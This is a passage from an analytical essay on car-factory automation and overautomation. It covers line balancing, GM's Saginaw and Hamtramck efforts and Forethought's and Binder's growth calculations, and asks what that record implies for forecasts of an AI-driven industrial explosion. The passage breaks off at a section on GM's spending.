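# What factory overautomation episodes imply for forecasts of an AI-driven industrial explosion

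## What is a lights-out factory, and what is an industrial explosion?

A lights-out factory is a factory, or part of one, meant to run with no people on the floor, so called because robots can work in the dark. Harbour and Schmidt's *Tomorrow's Factories Will Need Better Processes, Not Just Better Robots* recounts that Roger Smith, then chief executive of General Motors, was talking about such plants in 1982, and that Elon Musk of Tesla took up the idea a generation later. An industrial explosion is a newer idea and so far hypothetical. It would be a self-reinforcing rise in physical output, in which automated factories build more factories and robots. Its proponents expect it to begin some time after AI can do the work people now do, and some calculate that output would then double about once a year.

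An industrial explosion would need something close to lights-out production across most of heavy industry, so past attempts at a single lights-out plant are evidence about the forecast. Interpreting that evidence is easier with some knowledge of how a factory line works and why some parts of it were automated long before others.

### Stations and cycle time

A production line splits the work of making a product into small tasks done at separate stations along the line. At each station, workers or machines do one set of operations on a unit before a conveyor carries it on. Cycle time is the time a station takes to do its work on one unit.

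*ABSALOM* (Scholl, Fliedner and Boysen, 2008) gives the standard mathematical form of the planner's problem. Each task has a duration, and some tasks must finish before others can start. The planner assigns every task to a station so that this order holds and no station's tasks add up to more than a common time limit, *c*. A station whose tasks take less than *c* stands idle for the difference in every cycle. The efficiency of the line is the total task time divided by the product of *c* and the number of stations.

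Suppose a line has three stations that take 50, 55 and 60 seconds per unit. The line can finish one unit a minute, the first station waits ten seconds in each cycle and the second waits five, and efficiency is 165/180, or about 92%. If a robot at the third station slows to 75 seconds, output drops from 60 units an hour to 48, although the other two stations work as fast as before. Speeding those two up would not raise output. The University of Colorado's *The Future of Robotic Assembly* states the general principle that the slowest contributor sets the throughput of the whole factory.

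Car plants produce roughly one vehicle a minute. AllAboutLean's *The Grand Tour of German Automotive* gives 63 seconds per vehicle for the single final assembly line at BMW's Munich plant, and The Drive's *Magical Mystery Plant Tour* gives 60 seconds for Toyota's Takaoka plant and 54 for Ford's in Dearborn. At Dearborn's pace, a nine-minute stoppage means ten fewer trucks.

### The four stages of a car plant

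BMW Group divides car production at its Leipzig plant into four typical stages. The press shop stamps sheet-metal parts out of coiled steel and aluminium. In the body shop, robots weld those parts into a car body. The paint shop adds rust protection, sealer, primer and colour. In final assembly, workers fit trim, wiring, seats and other parts to the painted body. A lift or conveyor also brings the body together with the engine and axles, a step the industry calls the marriage.

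Automation varied widely across these stages. John Paul MacDuffie and Frits Pil surveyed car plants around the world in 1989 and again in 1993–94. *From Fixed to Flexible* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1996) gives the averages below for the 43 plants that took part both times.

| Stage | What the survey counted | 1989 | 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body welding | Welds that machines placed | 63% | 69% |
| Painting | Surface painted and sealer laid by machine, weighted by labour | 36% | 39% |
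| Final assembly | Labour content that machines had taken over | 1% | 2% |

Welding was automated first partly because it is risky for people. In Michigan Public's *Even In The Robot Age, Manufacturers Need The Human Touch* (2019), Jeff Moore, then Volvo's head of manufacturing in the Americas, pointed to the heat, sparks and high current. Welding also suits a machine that can do little except repeat one motion precisely, because the car body is rigid steel and jigs hold it in a known position. Fully automated body-shop lines work in a stop-and-go rhythm, according to *Why robots are focusing on final assembly processes* by Vilarrasa, Vidal-Ribas and colleagues, so the robot works on a stationary body. Painting is similar where the surface is easy to reach. In the 1990s, most plants in the survey used machines to apply all of the primer and top coat, but workers still touched up the interior,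 where the spray robots left gaps.

Final assembly differs in almost every way. The car body moves past the workers continuously, at around 100 millimetres a second, and it shakes. Workers also have to handle parts that bend, such as cables. Engineers long thought it practically impossible to automate many of these operations, so they didn't design the parts for robots. Vilarrasa and colleagues work for ABB, a robot maker with an interest in presenting the problem as newly solvable, but Harbour and Schmidt, consultants who don't sell robots, describe similar difficulties. They stress that most plants build several models at once in a mix that shifts with demand, and that reprogramming machines to follow it would be expensive if it were possible at all. At the Volvo plant, one worker attached drive shafts to several kinds of engine, checking part numbers against a sheet of paper.

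The exceptions fit this account. Machines sealed and installed the windscreen in 67% of the plants that MacDuffie and Pil surveyed, and fitted the wheels in half of them. Installing windscreens by hand often led to defects, fitting wheels by hand strained workers, and fairly simple equipment could do either job. Plants also had an economic reason to stop at such jobs. More automation in the body and paint shops reduced the labour a plant needed, but in final assembly the extra maintenance labour often cancelled out the saving.

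Workers on the line also find ways to improve the process, which a count of tasks doesn't capture. At Volvo's marriage point, rubber bands held the radiator back while the body came down over it, but a laser sensor repeatedly detected that the radiator was out of place. The workers who had to correct it grew tired of doing so, and one of them thought of a small plastic piece that held the radiator properly. Forecasters of an industrial explosion expect AI to make many cognitive contributions like this one. The bending cable and the shaking car body are a different kind of obstacle.

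Recent figures show the same ordering of the stages. Harbour and Schmidt put paint shops in most mature markets at more than 90% automated. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?*, Werner Geiger of the consultancy Agamus Consult puts final assembly in Western Europe at 20 to 35%, while a robotics executive told Assembly Magazine that the figure for final assembly lines is 5%. Such gaps can easily arise because some plants count production steps, others the labour saved, and others the time a car spends in automated stations. For the same reason, recent figures are hard to compare with older ones, and the difference between Geiger's figure and the 2% of 1993–94 does not establish a trend.

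### Lights-out, overautomation, utilisation, ramp-up

Strictly, a lights-out factory is one where human hands never touch the product. In practice, the term usually means a plant with no operators, though it may have technicians. Assembly Magazine describes a FANUC plant in Japan that builds the company's own robots and can run this way for up to 600 hours (25 days), with people present only for maintenance and trouble. A Philips plant in the Netherlands makes electric razors with nobody on the line except a few quality specialists at the end. Other manufacturers run lights-out only on the night shift.

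"Fully automated" can be used more loosely than that. The magazine calls a Milwaukee factory that A.O. Smith opened in the early 1920s the first fully automated plant. It made a car frame every eight seconds and still had 180 operators. They turned out up to 10,000 frames a day, whereas 2,000 people working by hand had made 3,000, so output per worker rose about 37-fold. A plant can gain enormously from automation and still miss a lights-out target, and the two outcomes have different implications for a forecast.

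Lights-out production is more common in process industries such as chemicals and beverages, and in microchip manufacturing, where human contact can contaminate the product. It remains rare in factories that assemble products from separate parts. Enno de Boer of the consultancy McKinsey told the magazine that removing the last 30% of operators is inherently expensive. Still, the research firm Gartner expects at least one carmaker to run a fully automated assembly line before the end of the decade.

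Overautomation means giving machines work that people would do more cheaply or reliably at the time, so that output falls or costs rise. MacDuffie and Pil saw plants working overtime, and sometimes a third shift, because some automated equipment failed as much as 30% of the time. Companies in every region were removing such equipment, including machines that fitted tyres and doors. The definition includes "at the time" because these failures may not be permanent. MacDuffie and Pil said machines could do these jobs, and they blamed poor equipment design and some plants' inexperience with maintenance.

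Utilisation is actual output as a share of what the installed equipment could produce. A line built for 60 cars an hour that averages 42 has a utilisation of 70%. Adding machines can lower utilisation. In some of the surveyed plants, engineers had crowded so many robots into one space that they blocked each other and sat idle for much of each cycle, and removing some could raise the utilisation of the rest. Utilisation matters to the forecasts because they assume automated factories will run day and night.

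Ramp-up is the period between a plant's first product and its planned rate of output. It follows construction, and accounts of fast factory building often leave it out. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. Those eight months don't include the ramp-up. RoboFab, where the American company Agility makes humanoid robots, is still ramping up. It produces an estimated 150 to 500 robots a year, or 1.5 to 5% of its stated target of 10,000, according to the same report.

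### The industrial explosion and its three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest general outline of the idea. They call it a rough research note and are less confident in it than in their other work. They start from the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical runaway improvement in AI that would follow once AI systems do AI research themselves. They argue that an industrial explosion would come later, because cognitive work leaves far more data and avoids the frictions of the physical world, which makes it easier to automate than physical work. They also expect the industrial explosion to move more slowly at first. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions.

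They divide the process into three stages.

In the **AI-directed human labour** stage, people still do the physical work, and AI systems tell them how to do it better. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could follow each job, advise in real time and redesign the process based on what it observes. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-time gain in physical output of about tenfold, by multiplying a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers moving into manual jobs. The first two factors come from current gaps between average and top performers, so the estimate assumes that AI direction could close most of those gaps everywhere. The stage ends when people cannot work any more efficiently.

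**Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines take over the remaining physical work, at first gradually, until they can do every task better than the best manual workers. From then on, machines can make more machines without human labour. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would reproduce itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many early robots might be humanoid, because most existing equipment suits human bodies, and more specialised designs would follow. Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of this stage by the robot doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots and other machines that do physical work takes to double. Their tentative estimate of the initial doubling time is on the order of a year.

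**Nanotechnology.** Large machines eventually reach a physical limit on how fast they can build. Smaller things replicate faster. Bacteria, for example, multiply faster than animals. Designers would therefore build ever smaller machines, and doubling times might fall to days or weeks.

Factory history bears on the second stage, in which machines must do everything a plant's workforce does, because the builders of lights-out factories were attempting the same thing. The first stage keeps people on the factory floor, and the third has precedents in biology but none in industry. Car plants are an apt comparison because, as the economic forecaster Damon Binder notes, a humanoid robot consists of much the same things as a car (metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors). Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) concentrates on the second stage and assumes no new technology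 beyond AI that can do human cognitive work. In response to the difficulty of automating final assembly, Binder argues that production demands dexterity today because engineers designed every process around people with hands, and that they could design it differently for machines.

### Three ways the record could change a forecast

Three features of the factory record bear on such a forecast, and each may affect a different part of it. Companies such as General Motors and Tesla set out to remove people from the line and missed their targets. New plants, including automated ones, took a long time to reach their planned output. Even the plants that worked well kept human workers.

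In a simple version of an industrial explosion, physical output doubles every year from today and grows 1,024-fold in ten years. If missed targets delay the start by three years, growth by the same date is 128-fold, but the curve is otherwise unchanged. If slow ramp-ups instead stretch the doubling time to two years, growth is 32-fold, and the proportional gap keeps widening. If some work still needs people, output may reach a ceiling. In Binder's illustration, with one task in 20 left to people, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, though he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. The question is whether the record of overautomation justifies adjusting the date, the growth rate or the ceiling, and by how much.

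## How do forecasters arrive at an economy that doubles every year?

An economy without human workers can double only as fast as its machines can build a second set of machines. Forecasters have estimated how long that takes in three ways. They have compared the value of factories with what those factories produce in a year, calculated how soon a robot would earn back its price, and traced what every industry buys from every other. Each method assumes AI that can do human work and, after some adjustment, gives a doubling time of roughly a year. Most of the assumptions about factories are in those adjustments.

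### Capital divided by yearly output

The simplest method comes from Forethought. Suppose a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion worth of new equipment a year. If all factories were like it, the capital stock could double in a year. A factory that made half as much would take two years to produce its own value.

Davidson and Hadshar apply this reasoning to all of US manufacturing, using national accounts figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In 2022 manufacturers held $5.4 trillion of physical capital, and their value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) was $2.6 trillion. Dividing capital by value added gives about 2.1 years. The published note has both figures in billions, but trillions must be right, since $2.6 trillion is about a tenth of US GDP in that year. The ratio is the same either way. The formula in the note's summary table is also upside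 down.

The 2.1 years is a payback time, which equals the doubling time only if all the new machines start work together at the end of the period. If each machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock compounds continuously at 2.6/5.4, or 48% a year, and doubles in 0.69/0.48 = 1.4 years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Davidson and Hadshar use the first assumption, which gives slower growth.

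They then make three adjustments. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time a little. Value added also has to cover labour, which they put at very roughly half of costs, but they expect robots to cost less than workers and think that running factories day and night would more than make up the difference. Finally, they suppose that superhuman AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from 2.1 years to between six months and one year. Without this last adjustment, the estimate stays near two years.

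The method counts the capital inside manufacturing but not the power stations, mines and roads that would have to grow alongside it. It also treats all manufacturing output as if it could be machinery, when much of it is food, medicine and consumer goods.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

For their second estimate, Davidson and Hadshar suppose that humanoid robots able to do any manual job appear tomorrow, with AI directing them as well as the best human workers direct themselves. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three shifts a day, and they assume it would be twice as productive as the average worker, so its work would be worth 3 × 2 × $40,000 = $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, within the $30,000 to $150,000 range they give for current humanoids, it would earn back its cost in 100/240 of a year, or five months.

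Binder calculates that a robot would pay for itself in about six weeks. He assumes it costs $30,000, replaces one worker at $30 an hour, and runs for all 8,760 hours of the year. Its work is then worth $262,800 a year, and 30,000/262,800 is 0.11 of a year.

The two forecasters value a year of robot work almost equally, but their payback times differ because they assume different robot prices. At $100,000, Binder's robot would pay for itself in 20 weeks. His $30,000 is a guess at the price in mass production. He puts current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. The robot's hours and working speed matter just as much as its price. If it works at half a person's pace for 6,000 hours a year, its work is worth $90,000, and it pays for itself in four months at $30,000 or 13 months at $100,000.

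Even a correct payback time would not be a doubling time, because a robot needs somewhere to work and a factory has to build it. Davidson and Hadshar correct for this. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If the manufacturer spreads that cost over ten years, and the stock of robots and factories now has to double in one year, the robots made in that year must carry ten times as much of it. Let *s* be the share of the robot's price that pays for plant, and *T* the doubling time in years. Then

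*T* = 0.42 × (1 − *s* + *s* × 10/*T*).

*T* is 1.1 years if plant makes up a fifth of the price and 2.0 years if it makes up the whole price. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to two years, partly for this reason and partly because doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks. They then lower the estimate to about a year or less, suggesting that half the cost of a robot may be human cognitive labour, which AI would supply almost for free. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

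Their note is not quite consistent about the initial doubling time, which is on the order of a year in the main text and "a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of the appendix. The precedents they mention fit the slower figure better. Output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years while demand was strong, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

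### An economy with one product

The third method is based on what production physically uses up, and it uses dollar values for robots as little as possible. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts written before his article, describes it in full. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and is easiest to follow with a single product.

Imagine an economy that contains only one kind of machine, which makes copies of itself. There are 100 of them, and together they build 80 a year. Making those 80 uses up 30 machines as parts and raw material, and another eight replace worn-out machines. That leaves 42 to add to the stock, so it grows by 42% a year and doubles in 0.693/0.42 = 1.65 years. This economy already reinvests everything it makes, so no economy with the same technology can grow faster. Economists call this maximum the von Neumann growth rate.

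Real economies grow far more slowly for two reasons. People consume about four-fifths of what the US economy produces, according to Binder, and extra machines are of little use without extra workers to run them. If machines do all the work, growth no longer requires more workers, and most of the share that people now consume could go to building more machines.

The example also shows why utilisation matters so much. If the machines run for twice as many hours, they build 160 a year and use up 60. If they wear out with age, replacements still take eight, which leaves 92 and more than doubles the growth rate. If they wear out with use, replacements take 16, which leaves 84. Binder assumes that machines wear out with age. Assuming they wear out with use would lower his growth rates by 2.5 to 9 percentage points, depending on how hard the factories run.

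By the same arithmetic, breakdowns cut growth by more than they cut output. If every machine in the example were down 30% of the time, like the worst equipment in MacDuffie and Pil's survey, output would fall to 56 and inputs to 21, while replacements would stay at eight, leaving 27 machines for growth. Growth would fall by 36%, and the doubling time would rise from 1.65 to 2.6 years.

### What 400 sectors add

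With more than one product, growth depends on the whole chain of suppliers. Suppose a machine in a machine shop builds one new machine a year from two tonnes of steel, and a machine in a steel mill produces four tonnes a year. Building one machine a year then takes one machine in the shop and half a machine in the mill. Growth is 1/1.5, or 67% a year, rather than the 100% calculated from the shop alone. The economy reaches that rate only if two-thirds of its machines are in shops and one-third are in mills.

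Input-output tables supply the same information for a real economy. Government statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, and compile the answers into a table in which each column is a kind of recipe, such as the dollars of steel, electricity and machining in a dollar of cars. Binder combines the US tables for 2017 with official data on how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. If every sector grows at the same rate *g* and nobody consumes anything, the books balance when

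*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each sector. *A* holds the inputs used up per dollar of output, *D* the replacement of worn-out capital per dollar of output, and *K* the stock of capital needed per dollar of output. Only one growth rate allows positive output in every sector, and the solution also determines the mix of sectors that can sustain it. That growth rate, *g*, is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*K*. In the one-product example, *A* is 30/80, *D* is 8/80 and *K* is 100/80, which gives 1.25/0.525 = 2.38, and one divided by 2.38 is 0.42, as before.

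Binder uses 398 existing sectors and adds two, for robots and for computing. No official data exist for a robot industry, so he builds one by mixing the inputs of machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicles (20%) and electrical equipment (10%). He bases its capital requirements on car manufacturing and assumes that its factories have no workers.

Each robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it can work four times as many hours. The AI that controls the robots and the AI that replaces office workers both run in data centres. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, and Binder estimates that it can do the thinking of about 130 workers. That figure relies on Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

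Binder then calculates growth at four levels of utilisation. "Current" is how plants actually operate. "Full production" removes idle time within the existing shifts. "Emergency" is round-the-clock operation, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last is a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week.

| Utilisation | Growth per year, free labour | Growth per year, central robot and computing costs | Growth per year, costs ten times higher | Doubling time at central costs |
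|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

The claim that output would double every year comes from the central growth rate of 0.79 a year, which compounds to make an economy 2.2 times as large after twelve months. Binder expects an autonomous economy to run somewhere between the emergency level and the theoretical maximum, since robots could do maintenance and change tools faster than human crews. However, the survey data behind these benchmarks come from plants staffed by people, and he applies them to plants without them.

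In this economy machinery takes up 17.1% of output, against 1.1% today, and construction 19.5%, against 4.7%. Robots account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%, so free labour would raise the central rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his own table growth at emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.46, a drop of more than 40%, and the doubling time rises to 1.5 years. The worst case may be higher than tenfold. If Carlsmith's range extends equally far in both directions, its upper end is 100 times the central estimate.

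Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found rates similar to the US rate. He had to use only 45 sectors for this, which lowers the US figure from 0.61 to 0.54. His US model has 398 sectors, but its capital data cover only about 70 industries, so many sectors share the same capital figure.

### Energy, delays and consumption

The rate of 0.79 depends on the assumptions that raw materials stay as cheap as they are now, that new equipment works as soon as someone builds it, and that people consume nothing. Binder relaxes each assumption.

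Metal supply has little effect on growth. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much capital per tonne after several doublings, and iron mines 1.5 times, which together would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, since building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would largely exhaust the reserves, and at 0.79 a year the economy reaches that size in under two years. Coal would last, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so Binder models a switch to electricity. Growth falls to 0.50 a year with nuclear power at the costs projected for 2030, and to 0.45, or a doubling every 18 months, with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage would not power factories through the night, so running them around the clock on solar power would require more batteries and slow growth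 further.

In Binder's summary, higher mining and energy costs lower the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.70. Delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings lower it further to 0.59, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years.

Consumption has the largest effect. In the simple version, an economy that reinvests half of its output grows half as fast, so Binder has it doubling every 20 months rather than every ten. The more formal version is a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The best growth rate is then (*g* − *ρ*)/*θ*, where *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Surveys and estimates put *θ* between one and two. With *θ* at 1.5 and *ρ* at 10% a year, values that reproduce Binder's published figures to within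 rounding, growth falls from 0.59 to about 0.32 a year and the economy doubles every 2.2 years.

Binder doubts that anyone would save so little in practice, because countries and companies compete. He notes that if two equal countries could both grow at 0.80 a year, the one that reinvested everything would produce twice as much within two years as the one that reinvested half. This argument is about politics, and the input-output data have no bearing on it. Yearly doubling therefore depends on reinvesting nearly all output in machinery.

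### How today's economy would get there

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States doesn't have that mix because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little metal and machinery. In the second part of the series, Binder estimates how long it would take to reach that mix.

He begins with a simplified case. Investors divert a share *s* of today's output *Y* into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate *g*. Its capital *K* changes by *gK* + *sY* a year, and starting from nothing it reaches (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1) after *t* years. If an economy needs capital worth *k* years of output, the automated sector matches the old economy when its capital reaches *kY*, and so total output has doubled after

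*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*).

With *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, doubling takes 4.5 years if investors divert 13% of output, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, and 12.5 years if they divert only 0.1%. Binder reports about five and twelve years. The starting investment matters little because a sector compounding at this rate soon outgrows it. The growth rate matters much more. Halving *g* to 0.3 would lengthen the 4.5 years to 6.9.

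Binder's fuller model follows 71 sectors and finds the fastest route to the new mix while keeping current consumption constant. Metals and machinery double within months. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors because they are already large and need a lot of capital, so Binder uses them as the best single measure of the economy's size. At emergency utilisation, utilities double after 2.4 years, reach four times their current output after 3.8 years and eight times after 4.9. At current utilisation, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. When he includes construction delays and lets people consume part of the growth, the first doubling takes four to five years in the most plausible cases, and almost seven if the economy saves 30% of its output and new capital takes a year to come into use.

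Even if the model is right, these figures mean that we should not expect yearly doubling in the first years. Starting from nearly zero, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year, which Binder considers broadly consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimates of robot production. He also acknowledges that the model starts with a mature automated economy. In practice, builders may still be learning how to construct automated plants, which would add time. But industry will probably have shifted towards automation before AI can do everything, which he expects to save time.

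### Why growth might speed up

All of these calculations keep technology fixed. Davidson and Hadshar argue that growth would accelerate, because robots that are twice as easy to make can double their numbers twice as fast. Their argument relies on learning curves, which describe how a product becomes cheaper as its makers gain experience. The useful quantity is the number of times production has to double before the cost halves.

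Published estimates of how many doublings it takes for a growth rate to double vary widely. They run from 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy, and the figure for the whole economy is 3. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as an outlier. For robots, they found a single estimate of one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data. They say that no trustworthy data exist, and they guess that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

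That range has large consequences. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take ten years without any learning, 7.5 years if the doubling time halves after every five doublings, 5.4 years if it halves after every three, and two years if it halves after every one. A curve estimated over a few doublings may not hold for many more. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that the Earth has enough sunlight for about a billion times as many humanoid robots as exist now, and by the time the stock grew that large, it would double in less than a second on their steepest curve. They take a more sensible limit from animals, noting that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

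Binder's results raise another difficulty for the learning argument. Robots make up 1.4% of output in his fastest-growing economy, and even free robots and free computing would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. Cheaper robots would barely speed up growth unless buildings, machine tools and metals became cheaper at a similar pace. Davidson and Hadshar hope that factories and other equipment will improve too, but they concede that one kind of capital with a less favourable learning curve could hold back the rest.

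In the third part of his series, Binder describes another way to speed up growth, without new technology. Today's production methods economise on workers because they are expensive. If labour were nearly free, companies could drop the offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems that exist only for people, build cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. If robots did the work, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers might beat a 2017 mill with five. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about the savings on offices and services for workers, which raise the rate only to 0.88. The other gains depend on parameters he describes as more uncertain.

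This part of the series also casts doubt on Forethought's first estimate, which required AI management to at least halve the doubling time. Binder reports that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more per unit of input than the average plant, and he attributes roughly a third of that gap to things AI could fix, such as poor management. That is a gain of about 17%, though AI might do better than today's best plants. The two forecasts reach a one-year doubling time by different routes, Forethought's through better management and Binder's through longer running hours and a better mix of industries. They are not fully independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with drawing their attention to the capital method, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts.

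MacAskill and Moorhouse take another route in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI labour rivals human research effort, they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years, which would probably lead to explosive industrial expansion. In their account, research improves the machines, so growth doesn't have to wait for experience on the factory floor.

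### What the calculations assume about factories

These results are all conditional on AI that can do human work. Forethought's yearly figure assumes the full automation of cognitive labour. Binder writes that current systems are not close to that point and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and he allows that they may be right. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

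The calculations depend on capable AI and also on factories that run without workers, operate most of the week, and reach full output soon after construction.

| Calculation | Result | Automation | Utilisation | Commissioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, capital divided by output | About 2 years, adjusted to 1 or less | Robots do all physical work, and AI management at least doubles the pace | Day and night | Factories take about a year to build; no ramp-up |
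| Forethought, robot payback | 5 months, adjusted to about 1 year | Robots do every manual task at twice the average worker's rate | Three shifts | Factories take 1–2 years to build; no ramp-up |
| Binder, robot payback | 6 weeks | An hour of robot work replaces an hour of human work | 8,760 hours a year | Robots work fully from the first day |
| Binder, input-output model | 0.79 a year, or doubling in about 10.5 months | No workers in any sector | Wartime emergency level | Immediate in the central case |
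| Binder, transition from today's economy | Utilities double in 2.4 years, or in 4–5 with delays and consumption | No workers in any sector from the start | Wartime emergency level | Immediate, or after a fixed delay of up to a year |
| Binder, re-chosen production methods | Doubling in 4–8 months | No workers, and no facilities for them | Wartime emergency level | As fast as the quickest projects so far |

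## What happened when manufacturers tried to take people off the line?

Most of the growth calculations start by assuming factories that already run without workers. General Motors in the 1980s and Tesla in 2017–18 tried to go a long way in that direction, and both announced targets in advance, so their plans can be compared with the results.

This section covers these two companies because their automation efforts are known as failures. Factories that automated heavily without much trouble rarely make the news, so these cases can show how long a setback lasts, what it costs and what a company does next, but not how often heavy automation fails.

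### GM's factory of the future in Saginaw

General Motors lost $763 million in 1980, the second annual loss in its 72-year history. According to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, Roger Smith, who became chairman the following year, came back from a visit to a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate to compete. In 1982 the company announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan. GM envisioned 4,000 robots running production there and cutting up to two years from its five-year production cycle.

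That was a very large number at the time. *GM Centennial* (Weber, 2008), a history of the company's plants, reports that GM owned 302 robots in 1980. It dates the "Factory of the Future" project to 1984 and says the goal was 14,000 robots company-wide by the end of the decade. The two accounts may describe a single plant and a wider programme with the same name, or one of them may have the date wrong.

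GM's Vanguard plant in Saginaw was much smaller than the announcement suggested. It made axles and had 12 assembly cells, more than 50 robots and a fleet of automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carts that carry parts. If GM meant all 4,000 robots for this site, it installed little more than 1% of them. The equipment cost $52 million, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, a short web page compiled from press reports. GM planned for 42 hourly workers across two shifts and none on the third, so at least the night shift would have been lights-out.

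Vanguard began making axles in the autumn of 1986. In tests the next year, it switched from one axle design to another in less than ten minutes, and in 1988 it started supplying parts for cars that GM sold. It never reached the lights-out goal, and GM closed it in August 1992, ten years after the announcement. Some of its techniques went to other GM plants. Weber describes Vanguard as a test facility, and $52 million was a modest price for a test at a company of GM's size. The test never led to the factory GM had announced, which was the larger failure.

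### Detroit-Hamtramck

GM was meanwhile putting robots into full-sized car plants. The best known is Detroit-Hamtramck, which opened in 1985 at a cost of about $500 million, with 260 robots and 50 guided vehicles. Weber counts 2,000 programmable devices in total, including the robots. People still worked on the plant's lines, so it was never a lights-out project, but GM expected its new plants to build better cars in greater numbers and more cheaply than its competitors could.

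*Results*, from the same set of University of Texas web pages, reports that the plant was still running at half its capacity a year after it opened. Robots smashed into cars, damaged each other, fitted the wrong parts and sprayed paint where it didn't belong. The guided vehicles broke down often. The monitoring computers produced more data than workers could read in time to adjust the robots. All of this comes from one 1991 press article, and stories about robots damaging each other probably get exaggerated as they are retold.

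The capacity figure is more credible than the anecdotes because it has some independent support. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a teaching case about executives who failed, reports that glitches in computer-integrated systems kept some GM plants at 50% of capacity. But faults may not explain the whole shortfall. A plant can also run at half capacity because the company can't sell more cars, and GM's share of US car sales fell to 41% in 1986.

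The problems lasted for years. Internal reports showed that Japanese carmakers' cost advantage had not shrunk by 1985, after four years of heavy spending. By 1986 GM had become the industry's high-cost producer. Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan of UCLA, whose work the Tuck case cites, found that productivity in GM's plants fell further between 1984 and 1991, when the new equipment should have been raising it.

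The case also compares output per employee, which was 11.7 cars a year at GM, 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. This probably exaggerates the gap in factory performance, because GM made more than two-thirds of the parts in its cars. A company that buys more parts from suppliers needs fewer employees per car, however well its factories run.

Two other GM projects from the same years make it harder to blame the robots alone. One was Buick City in Flint, Michigan, where GM rebuilt old factories and installed 250 robots, almost as many as at Hamtramck. GM also cut stocks of parts there from five or six days' supply to four hours' and let teams work on stationary cars. The complex kept running for nearly 15 more years. In 1999 the research firm J.D. Power rated it the highest-quality car plant in the world, and GM built the last Buick LeSabre there the same year.

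The second project was NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota in an old GM plant in Fremont, California. Assembly had cost far more there than at any other GM plant. Toyota ran the plant with its own production methods, and more than three-quarters of the workers came from the old workforce. Within five years NUMMI was as efficient as Toyota's plants in Japan. Weber attributes the improvement to teamwork, training and just-in-time supply rather than robots. Tesla later took over the building.

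### How much GM spent

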